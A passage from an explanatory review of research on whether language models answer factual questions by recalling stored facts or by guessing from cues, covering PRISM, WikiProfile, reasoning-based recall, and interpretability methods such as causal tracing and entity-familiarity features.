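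Cao and colleagues also built a version of LAMA in which every answer to a given kind of question was equally common. On average, the five most common answers covered only 8% of the questions, but BERT's five most common predictions still covered 52%. Its accuracy fell from 30% on LAMA to 16%. Part of this drop may be because a test that gives every town equal weight contains more obscure towns, which BERT had less chance to learn about, a problem that the comparison with hidden subjects doesn't have.

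In their oddest result, BERT correctly named where people had worked 11% of the time with the prompt "x used to work in y" and 40% of the time with "x was born in y", even though the second prompt asks about something else. The places BERT tends to put after "was born in" happened to match the answers in the test. Judging by the scores alone, the second prompt would have seemed better at retrieving facts BERT had learned.

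BERT is far smaller than current models and was trained to fill in blanks rather than hold conversations, so these percentages don't carry over to them. But the same cues are available to current models, and researchers have to test whether the models rely on them.

### How PRISM separates recall from cues and guesses

To do this, Saynova and colleagues built PRISM ("Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model behavior"), a procedure for collecting examples of different ways a model can arrive at a prediction. They built a separate dataset for each model, because models differ in what they have stored and which cues they respond to. The models were GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of Llama 2 (2023, 7 and 13 billion parameters).

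PRISM has three criteria. The first is fact completion, which requires the prompt to name a subject and a relation and the prediction to be of the right type, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The second is confidence, which requires the prediction to be among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt. The third is that the prediction doesn't depend on a heuristic. Together they define four scenarios, shown here with predictions by GPT-2 XL:

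| Scenario | Fact completion | Confident | Free of heuristics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | no | – | – | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | yes | no | – | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" |
| Heuristics recall | yes | yes | no | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
| Exact fact recall | yes | yes | yes | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

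Thomas Ong, from the last example, is a real person in the LAMA test, so the procedure first checks how popular he is. Saynova and colleagues measure popularity by average views of a subject's Wikipedia page in 2019, because Mallen and colleagues had found that models are more likely to have memorised facts about popular subjects. Ong's figure is 1,418, which is above the threshold of 1,000, so he stays in.

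They then give GPT-2 XL seven versions of the prompt, including "Thomas Ong holds a citizenship of" and "Thomas Ong, who is a citizen of", and record its top three predictions for each. "Singapore" is in the top three all seven times, which is enough for the prediction to count as confident.

Three filters check "Singapore" for surface cues. The first looks for overlap between the answer and the subject's name, and finds none. The second inserts the name into "… is a common name in the following country:" and checks whether "Singapore" is among the model's top ten continuations. The third runs the same check after replacing the name with a pronoun, as in "He is a citizen of", in case the wording alone suggests the answer. "Singapore" doesn't appear in either top ten. Because it passes all three filters and is correct, the example goes into the exact-recall set.

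For the guesswork set, Saynova and colleagues use real people and things below the page-view threshold, and keep a prediction if it makes the top three for only one wording. For example, GPT-2 XL gave "Ohio" for Joseph Clay, who came from Philadelphia, in just one wording. For heuristics recall, they use invented names, mostly from an online fantasy-name generator, after checking that none matches an entry in Wikidata, a large public database. A model can't have stored facts about people who don't exist, so its predictions about them must have another source. GPT-2 XL put "Ukraine" among its top predictions for Serok Nuvrome in six wordings, and the name filter found a cue in the name. For Balo Windhair, it put "Canada" among its top predictions in five wordings, the minimum to count as confident, and the cue was in the wording of the prompt.

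For GPT-2 XL, the exact-recall set contains 1,322 prompts about 191 facts, and the heuristics set contains 8,352 prompts. For the larger Llama 2, the exact-recall set contains 5,995 prompts about 601 facts. The sizes of these sets don't measure how often a model uses recall or heuristics, because Saynova and colleagues chose how many invented names to generate and designed the procedure to keep only clear examples. The sets also can't show what share of *correct* answers comes from heuristics, since no answer about an invented person is correct.

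### The audit of CounterFact

Their audit of an existing dataset comes closer to estimating that share. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of fact-completion prompts, in 2022 to study where models store facts, and others have often used it since. Meng and colleagues based their main conclusions on 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and they assumed that the model had recalled the fact when it was right.

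Saynova and colleagues judge 510 of these 1,209 items likely to rest on heuristics. The wording of the prompt was the cue in 335 of them, the person's name in 155, and both in 20. Only 205 items were suitable for the name filter in the first place, and it flagged 175 of those, or 85%. (Saynova and colleagues print 92.5%, which doesn't match their own counts.) Separately, they found 365 items whose subjects fall below the page-view threshold, so that GPT-2 XL is unlikely to have memorised the facts. The two groups overlap, with 172 items in both. Another 816 items have subjects above the threshold, and the filters flagged 338 of these. The remaining 478, about 40% of the 1,209, have a popular subject and no detected cue, and may be exact recall. (The page-view counts cover only 1,181 of the items.)

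The true number of recalled facts could be higher or lower than 478. A model can recall a fact even when the subject's name would have given away the answer, so some of the flagged items may have been recalled. Some of the 478 may also be lucky guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording for each fact and Saynova and colleagues couldn't run their confidence test on it.

Other items don't test recall. The prompt "[X] professionally plays the sport of ice" can only sensibly end in "hockey", whoever X is. Eight prompts contain the word "not". One of them is "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", and the dataset counts "French" as correct. Saynova and colleagues also added random noise to the model's representation of the subject. This should make an answer less probable if the model got it by recalling a fact about that subject, but for 22 items the answer became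 more probable.

### How far PRISM can be trusted

The filters show only that a model *could* have used a heuristic, as Saynova and colleagues acknowledge, and they can miss cues. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, so a person who had never heard of Thomas Ong might well guess his citizenship correctly. PRISM rules this out because GPT-2 XL did not list Singapore when asked where the name was common, but a cue might affect a model's answer to one prompt without showing up in its answer to another. The name filter also works only for people, which leaves a bigger gap for names of things. The exact-recall set also includes "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Japan", even though the name of this pop music style looks Japanese.

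The invented names give some idea of how much the filters miss. GPT-2 XL made another 1,771 confident predictions about them for which no filter found a cue, though it could not have stored facts about these names. In some cases, the model presumably drew on more famous people with the same surname, connecting "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Adolphe Trudeau" with Quebec. Saynova and colleagues left these predictions out of the heuristics set. For real people, the page-view threshold is supposed to catch what the filters miss, but it can't do so when a popular subject also has a revealing name.

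They set the thresholds by hand after inspecting examples. They believe small changes would make little difference, but they don't demonstrate it. Requiring a prediction to appear for five rewordings is also stricter for some relations than for others. Birthplace has only five wordings, so a prediction must appear for all of them, but country of origin has 16, so a prediction can be absent from 11 and still count as confident. Many of the wordings are nearly identical, such as "X is a citizen of" and "X, a citizen of", so agreement between them is weak evidence of a stable answer. Because any of the top three predictions counts, the "confident" answer may not be the one the model would give.

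Page views measure how many people looked up a subject, not how often the training text mentioned the particular fact. A well-known actor's page can have many visitors even if few texts mention where the actor was born. The threshold is also the same for all three models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 38 models on scholarly references and found that recall depends on both the model's size and how often the topic appears in the training data, and that larger models can recall facts about rarer topics. A threshold of 1,000 views may therefore be too low for GPT-2 XL, letting in facts it never stored, and too high for a large model of 2026, leaving out many that it can recall.

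The four sets produce different patterns of activity inside the models, which gives the categories some independent support. But this evidence comes from the same three models, all of them old and small by current standards. Saynova and colleagues published the final version of their work in 2025, and a search found no replications on models from 2025 or 2026. The procedure would need some adapting for many current models, because it treats the next token as the answer and these models write out their reasoning first. For now, the 40% from the CounterFact audit applies only to GPT-2 XL on one dataset, and there is no comparable estimate for the models people use now.

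## Question-only tests: stored facts that a model cannot always recall

Counting correct answers can also understate what a model has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned the invented biographies almost perfectly but still failed most questions about them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues look for the same gap between storage and recall in commercial models such as GPT-5, whose weights and training data outsiders can't inspect. In the title, empty shelves are facts a model never stored, and lost keys are stored facts it can't recall.

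### How WikiProfile separates storing from recalling

The WikiProfile test has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One of these facts is that the rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact. One is the article's text up to the answer, ending "Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at". The other gives the same background but ends with a question. Four more test whether the model knows the fact, using two wordings of a direct question ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two of a reversed one ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). The last four are multiple-choice versions of the previous four.

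The model answers every question eight times, and another language model grades the answers. The score for a question is

g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

and the model passes if g is above 0.5. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage questions, and it knows the fact only if it passes all four direct and reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues always test encoding without thinking, which means that the model must answer at once instead of writing out its reasoning first. They test knowledge both with and without thinking. This gives five possible profiles for each fact:

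| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Completes the passage and passes all four questions without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Completes the passage but needs thinking to pass all four | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Completes the passage but fails at least one question even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
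| Encoding failure | Can't complete the passage and fails at least one question even with thinking | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Can't complete the passage but passes all four with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

In the last profile, the model might infer the venue from other stored facts, such as which Manchester clubs hosted new bands in 1991.

GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%, while Google's August 2026 summary gives 26–34%.) With thinking, GPT-5 recalled 64% of the encoded facts it had missed, and Gemini 3 Pro recalled 58%. Across all the tested models that had been trained to think, the figure was between 40% and 65%. Thinking helped with only 5–20% of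 the facts that a model had not encoded.

The 13 models included four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model. Encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, to 23% in the largest, with 27 billion, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The largest model had stored many more facts than it could reliably recall.

The scoring rule accounts for some of the gap between encoding and recall, because a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. Among the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 83% and both reversed questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. A user who asks a single direct question would therefore get the right answer more often than the table suggests. The facts come from Wikipedia, and models have probably encoded a smaller share of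 facts from sources that are copied less often.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of the facts from the most-viewed articles with the fifth from the least-viewed. GPT-5 had encoded 98% of the popular facts and 91% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 78% of the popular ones but only 53% of the rare ones. Thinking raised these shares to 94% and 79%. On this evidence, recall is a larger problem than storage for the strongest models, although earlier researchers had mostly attributed errors about rare subjects to limited storage capacity.

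Models show a similar gap on reversed questions. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't name A when given B, which researchers call the reversal curse. For GPT-5, about half of the failures to recall an encoded fact directly occurred only on reversed questions. When the questions were multiple-choice, GPT-5 did better on the reversed ones, passing 91% of them and 86% of the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model has stored the association in both directions and has trouble only producing the answer.

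That conclusion depends on the wrong options being hard to rule out. One of the reversed questions asks which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question itself rules out Friends Again, and a model that has stored who played in Deacon Blue can rule out that band too, even if it has not linked Paterson to Love and Money. Some of the models' success on multiple-choice questions may come from this kind of elimination.

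Success rates differed little between questions that used the article's wording and questions worded more conversationally. None of the 104 statistical comparisons by Calderon and colleagues showed a significant effect. But they compared success rates over the whole set, so a model could still fail on different facts under each wording.

### Why thinking helps with simple questions

It is not obvious why thinking should help a model name the place where a band first played, since the answer doesn't require several steps of reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models that can run with or without thinking. Their main experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA Verified and on 1,000 simpler questions from EntityQuestions, such as who wrote a given book. They found evidence for two mechanisms by which thinking helps.

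Reasoning helps a model recall facts partly because it adds computation. Each extra token gives the model another run through its layers, so even meaningless words can help it find an answer. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The sentence helped less when it appeared only once, so switching the model into its thinking mode doesn't explain the whole gain.

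On nearly the same questions, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% with real reasoning, so the filler seems to account for most of the improvement on a single attempt. But filler fell short of real reasoning when the model had up to 100 attempts at each question and a single correct answer counted as solving it. On SimpleQA Verified, adding more filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens, after which they declined.

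The other mechanism is priming, in which the model writes down related facts that make the answer easier to retrieve. To test this separately, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. These facts helped much more than meaningless text of the same length and, over repeated attempts, recovered most of the benefit of thinking. Some could still mention the correct answer in another context, which might have served as a hint. When the researchers removed those facts too, the remaining facts helped less but still clearly beat the meaningless text.

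With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash once wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. When given its own list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. The list narrows the question to who came after the ninth king, so the model seems to have combined recall with a small inference.

A model can also invent facts in its reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 answers to each question and used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts in the reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, 41% of the final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71% and 32%.

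Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both invented facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared answers to the same question, and found a smaller gap in the same direction. This doesn't prove that the false facts caused the errors, because the researchers did not test the effect of inserting false facts. A model may simply get both the facts and the answer wrong on the same attempt.

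Keeping only the reasoning in which every fact was true would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But checking each fact requires a web search, and a user with a search tool could look up the answer instead.

Thinking may also improve a model's answers without improving its recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, by rewarding it for correct answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy on new questions from the same dataset, TriviaQA, rose from 60% to 70%. Its reasoning became slightly longer but not visibly better, and Ma and Hewitt say the trained model sometimes seems to just be guessing more accurately. On SimpleQA, where correct answers are harder to guess, its accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%.

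### Does completing a passage show that a fact is stored?

The priming experiment also raises a problem for WikiProfile's definition of encoding. The Wikipedia passage contains related facts, which could help a model retrieve a stored answer or infer one it never stored. For example, the Oasis passage mentions Manchester and the date of the gig. A model that has stored the names of the city's small venues, but nothing about this gig, could reasonably guess "the Boardwalk", and WikiProfile would then count the fact as encoded.

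Calderon and colleagues had a language model discard facts that a reader could guess from the passage, and they switched thinking off so that the model being tested couldn't reason its way to an answer. The smallest Gemma 3 model completed only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't give most answers away. In the Love and Money example, the passage names the band's other members, but a reader couldn't work out the name Bobby Paterson from it.

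These precautions work less well for large models. A large model has stored many more related facts from which it could infer an answer, and the experiment with filler suggests that models can do useful work without writing it down. Calderon and colleagues report that the strongest models still encode nearly all the facts even with a pass mark of 0.99 instead of 0.5. The higher mark rules out occasional lucky guesses, but a model that infers the Boardwalk from the passage could be right all eight times.

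A good control would use passages about events after a model's training ended. The model can't have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how much inference contributes. Until that is tested, it is safest to read the 95–98% as the share of facts that a model can produce with a helpful passage. The share it has stored may be somewhat lower, since some facts counted as stored but not recalled may never have been stored.

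The definition also helps resolve an apparent conflict with PRISM. In every model Calderon and colleagues tested, fewer than 0.5% of the facts were known without thinking but not encoded. This might suggest that models almost never answer correctly without having stored the fact, but the PRISM audit found possible surface cues behind many of GPT-2 XL's correct completions.

The two tests measure different things. WikiProfile excluded guessable facts from the start and required four correct answers, two of them to reversed questions. A model can guess from Lindgren's surname that she was born in Sweden, but it can't use the same clue to get from Sweden to Lindgren. WikiProfile would have no reversed question about her country of birth, because "Which author was born in Sweden?" has too many correct answers. PRISM's audit used only one prompt per fact and didn't check whether the facts were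 guessable.

Even if a guessable fact had not been filtered out, WikiProfile would probably have counted it as encoded, because a name that gives away the answer in the question also appears in the passage, where it can do the same. The 0.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how often models rely on heuristics when they answer ordinary questions correctly.

### Supplying the first token of the answer

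In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested a much smaller hint than a passage. They placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue. They compare this to giving someone the first sound of a word that is on the tip of their tongue.

The test covered 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and used three sets of English trivia and search questions. It excluded single-token answers because the hint would have been the whole answer. The hint corrected 40% to 50% of errors in all but the three weakest models, where the share was as low as a fifth. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected about the same share of them. Giving a random token instead lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible but wrong token also lowered it in a check on Llama 3.1.

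A hint that gives the first token of the answer provides information as well as a starting point. Sok and colleagues note that someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" could guess Paris without knowing the fact. To separate the two effects, they paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with that of its partner's answer. They matched the pairs so that the model gave the right and wrong tokens about the same probability before the hint, and used only questions for which the right token wasn't among its leading candidates. If the model used the hint only as information, it should continue from both tokens with the same confidence.

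Four models were tested, and either hint usually changed the answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the right start changed the answer on 74% of questions and the wrong start on 78%. The models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one on 60–67% of questions, where chance would be 50%. They seem to have stored something about many of these answers, but the preference is modest, and some of the corrected errors are probably good guesses from the hint.

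The models also answered many of the same questions correctly without a hint. When the smaller Llama wrote out its reasoning, it reached the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Sok and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model had encoded the fact. They credit the criterion to Calderon and colleagues, but Calderon and colleagues test encoding without any reasoning. One success in 16 attempts is also weak evidence of a stored fact, particularly when there are few plausible answers.

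Users can't apply the method because they would need to know the answer first. When the researchers had the smaller Llama try 36 possible first characters and pick the continuation it was most confident about, accuracy improved little. The right start was often among the options, but the model was usually more confident in its own wrong one.

### Short questions and long ones

People often ask for several facts at once. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests whether a model that answers a question correctly when asked it alone also gets that fact right in a longer reply. The test, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most-viewed pages and half from the least-viewed. Each topic has five short questions and one long query that asks for the same five facts. The 16 models tested were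 fairly small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

All but the two smallest models were more accurate on the short questions. For nearly every model, the two formats agreed on 73–78% of the facts. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues count the formats as agreeing when both answers are right or both are wrong, even if the two wrong answers differ. If a model were right 40% of the time in each format and the results were independent, the formats would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of the facts. The observed agreement is well above that, but every model was wrong in both formats more often than it was right in both.

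About a quarter of the facts got a right answer in one format and a wrong one in the other. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as a failure to retrieve stored knowledge consistently. That is plausible for many of the facts, but a lucky guess in one format would produce the same result, and SLAQ has only one wording for each short question.

Accuracy in the long replies fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Retrieving facts might become harder for models as a reply goes on. The later questions might also have been harder, because the language model that wrote them from each article could have started with the most basic facts. Accuracy on the same questions asked alone, broken down by their position in the long replies, would help show which explanation is right.

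The researchers also found what they call momentum. After four correct answers in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, but after three wrong ones it was correct only 24% of the time. They suggest that success and error reinforce themselves within a reply. But a mixture of easy and hard topics would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, with no influence of one answer on the next. After four correct answers, the topic is almost certainly an easy one, and the chance that the next answer is correct is

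(0.6⁵ + 0.2⁵) / (0.6⁴ + 0.2⁴) = 0.60

The same calculation gives 0.24 after three wrong answers. SLAQ deliberately mixes very popular topics with obscure ones, so the streaks are poor evidence that one error causes the next.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also switched off components of four of the smaller models, one at a time, to find which ones mattered for each answer. The important components overlapped a little more between formats when a model had answered correctly in both (0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it had been right in only one (0.27). A simple classifier using several such similarity measures could tell the two groups apart 76% of the time (the abstract gives 78%). A model can thus rely on partly different components for the same fact, depending on how someone asks for it.

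## Interventions inside the model: how a fact is retrieved

A model that answers "Sweden" from a stored fact about Astrid Lindgren should use different internal steps than one that answers from her surname. Researchers look for those steps by changing something inside a model while it computes an answer and measuring how the answer changes. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did this by switching off components one at a time. More precise methods have produced a fairly detailed account of how a transformer retrieves a fact, though recent work has complicated it. All these methods need access to a model's internal states, so most experiments use open models, many of them small.

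### Three methods on one prompt

A good model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The model splits the subject into four tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". An internal state is the row of numbers at one token's position after one layer. The model makes its prediction from the last layer's state at "of", so attention has to bring whatever the model has retrieved about the Space Needle to that position.

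Causal tracing tests which internal states can restore a correct answer after researchers have damaged the input. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which takes three runs. In the first, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its internal states. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the Space Needle prompt as an example, and "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in this first run.

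In the second run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens, so that the model loses most of the information about what the prompt refers to. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001. In the third run, they keep the noise but overwrite one internal state, such as the one at "le" in layer 15, with the state saved from the first run. The model then continues from there, and the researchers calculate

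indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

If restoring the state raised the probability to 0.5 (an invented figure), the effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the drop caused by the noise. Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a map of the states that matter. In practice, researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once.

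Attention knockout blocks a route between positions and leaves the subject intact. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) prevented the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions in a band of layers. In the example, "of" would receive nothing directly from "The Space Needle" in, say, layers 20 to 28, and the effect would be measured by how much the probability of "Seattle" falls. Moving the band to later layers shows where the transfer matters. The method can miss information that reached the last position in earlier layers, which is one reason to block a band of layers instead of a single one.

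The logit lens applies the model's final conversion into probabilities to a state from an earlier layer or another position, without changing anything in the model. Geva and colleagues credit it to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist. If "Seattle" ranks high when researchers apply it to the state at "le", that state probably contains information about Seattle. The result is approximate, particularly in early layers, because the model was trained to use this conversion after the last layer. The logit lens also can't show whether the model goes on to use the information.

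### Enrichment and extraction

Meng and colleagues traced factual statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States in the last layers at the last position also had large effects, as expected so close to the prediction.

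To check the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored a state at the subject while keeping the MLPs at that position at their damaged values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so their contribution had depended on the MLPs above them. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties of that subject, which attention later copies to the last position.

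Geva and colleagues studied this process in more detail in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. They applied the logit lens to the last token of each subject and checked how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens, excluding common words, also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half, a process they call subject enrichment. For Iron Man, the list included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. When a prompt begins with the subject, enrichment can't use any information about the question, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The state at "le" therefore can't depend on whether the prompt goes on to ask for the tower's city or its height.

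In attention knockout experiments, blocking attention to the words that express the relation lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%, and blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The subject mattered in later layers than the relation did. The last position seems to first take in what kind of answer the prompt needs and then extract the answer from the enriched subject.

Attention seems to do most of the extraction. For 68% of the prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's eventual answer first in the output of at least one attention sublayer at the last position, compared with 31% for MLPs. Just before extraction, the answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the subject's state, so attention was selecting it from many candidates. In 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found an attention head (one of the units that work in parallel in each attention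 sublayer) whose weights linked the subject to the answer. Some associations may therefore be stored in attention as well as in the MLPs.

The enriched state contains more than facts about the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the high-ranking tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The Wikipedia measure counts any uncommon word that appears in the retrieved paragraphs, whether or not the word is true of the subject. The model could produce a correct nationality from a loose association between the person and a region, without a stored fact about the person.

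### How recall differs from cues and guesses

Both teams studied prompts that the models completed correctly and treated the answers as recalled. Saynova and colleagues repeated the experiments on their PRISM datasets, which separate exact recall from heuristics, guesses and ordinary text. For causal tracing, they divided each effect by the total drop that the noise had caused, so that answers with high and low probabilities would be easier to compare. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

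| Scenario | Where causal tracing finds the largest effects | Drop in probability when the last position can't attend to the subject | Drop when it can't attend to the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Middle MLPs, last subject token | 80% | 15% |
| Guesswork | Late layers, last position | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | No decisive site | Little or none | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | Late layers, last position | 7% | 50% |

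Only exact recall gave the pattern that Meng and colleagues had described. It also depended more on the subject, and less on the other words, than the prompts of Geva and colleagues did.

When the logit lens was applied to attention outputs for guesses, the answer rarely ranked first, though it seemed to appear further down the list. Saynova and colleagues suggest that late MLPs at the last position raise the probability of a guess by combining the model's information about the subject and the relation. They suggest a similar role for late MLPs in heuristic answers, but the evidence is weaker because causal tracing found no decisive site for heuristics. That claim rests mainly on the logit lens, which doesn't test whether a state affects the answer.

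It is also surprising that blocking the subject had so little effect on heuristic answers, since an answer based on a surname must use the name somehow. This may be because the heuristics set combines cues from names with cues from the wording of the prompt. If "was born in" is enough to suggest "London", blocking the name should make no difference. Adding noise to the name would also hardly change such an answer, so causal tracing would have almost nothing to restore.

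Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixture of 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses. The average again peaked at the middle MLPs on the last subject token, although two-thirds of the prompts did not involve exact recall. The researchers suggest that the exact-recall prompts may have dominated the average because their answers had higher probabilities.

A simple average can hide the difference too. Suppose restoring the middle MLPs recovers 30% of the lost probability for recalled answers and 3% for all the others (invented figures). If a third of the answers are recalled, the average is

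(30 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 12%

which could still be the highest point on the map. Saynova and colleagues don't claim that the earlier results came from a mixture like theirs. But a peak in the average is clearly not enough to conclude that most of the answers were recalled.

They also trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from the tracing results for a single prompt. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 74% for the 13-billion-parameter version, where chance would be 25%. This is the closest thing so far to a detector of exact recall. However, the network may have learned only to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. That would be enough to do well, because PRISM uses popular subjects for exact recall but obscure or invented ones for guesses and heuristics. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that it could detect a heuristic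 answer about someone famous, such as Lindgren, which is the case that matters most for judging correct answers.

### Recognising a name without having the fact

Models represent whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for this signal in Gemma 2, a family of open Google models, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large set. Each feature is a fixed list of numbers, and researchers work out what it represents by checking which texts activate it.

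They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, across all four types of subject, they found features that were active almost only on known subjects and others active almost only on unknown ones. A feature for known subjects was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one for unknown subjects was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

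To test whether these features affect behavior, they added a multiple of a feature to the model's internal states, which researchers call steering:

new state = old state + α × feature

Adding the unknown feature made the smaller Gemma 2 chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, many of which it had previously answered. The model also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the unmodified model declined to answer, but it made something up when the known feature was added. Random features served as a control.

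Steering also changed how the model retrieved facts. The attention heads that extract attributes normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown feature reduced their attention to names, even known ones, and adding the known feature increased it.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that produces "I don't know" is active by default, and features for known entities suppress it. The paper suggests that hallucinations often occur when these features wrongly suppress the circuit.

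This means a model could answer without having the fact, because the signal depends on whether the name is familiar, not on whether the model has stored the particular fact the user asks about. For example, a model might have stored a great deal about Lindgren but not the town where she went to school. Her name could still suppress the refusal, and the model would then have to produce a town from other information, perhaps one that its training texts often mention near her name. If that town happened to be right, the answer would look just like a recalled fact.

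The experiments don't measure how often this happens. Steering with the known feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, so familiarity can't be the only thing that determines whether Gemma 2 answers. The added features were also about twice the size of the state they changed, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model could guess some of the facts used to label a subject as known. If it can guess a player's nationality from his name, it could need only one more correct answer for the player to count as known.

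A signal tied to the question would be more useful than one tied to the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in an earlier Gemma chat model, just before the model began to answer. They found a feature linked to expressions of uncertainty. When one right and one wrong answer were compared, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But it was selected to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the result gives no reason to think it would distinguish a correct guess from a recalled fact.

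### Different models and alternative paths

The account of enrichment was based on two GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from four families, using 100 correctly completed prompts for each. When they restored states at the last subject token, early MLPs had large effects in GPT and Llama models, as Meng and colleagues had found. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention had large effects too.

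A second test seemed to contradict this. Choe and colleagues restored a state but held either the attention or the MLP output in the most important layer at its damaged value. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, holding the MLP output removed 84% of the effect, while holding the attention output removed only 8%. In a third test, they blocked each component's output completely over five layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Blocking early attention in the Qwen model substantially reduced that number. They prefer the third test because, they argue, information can get around a single blocked attention layer.

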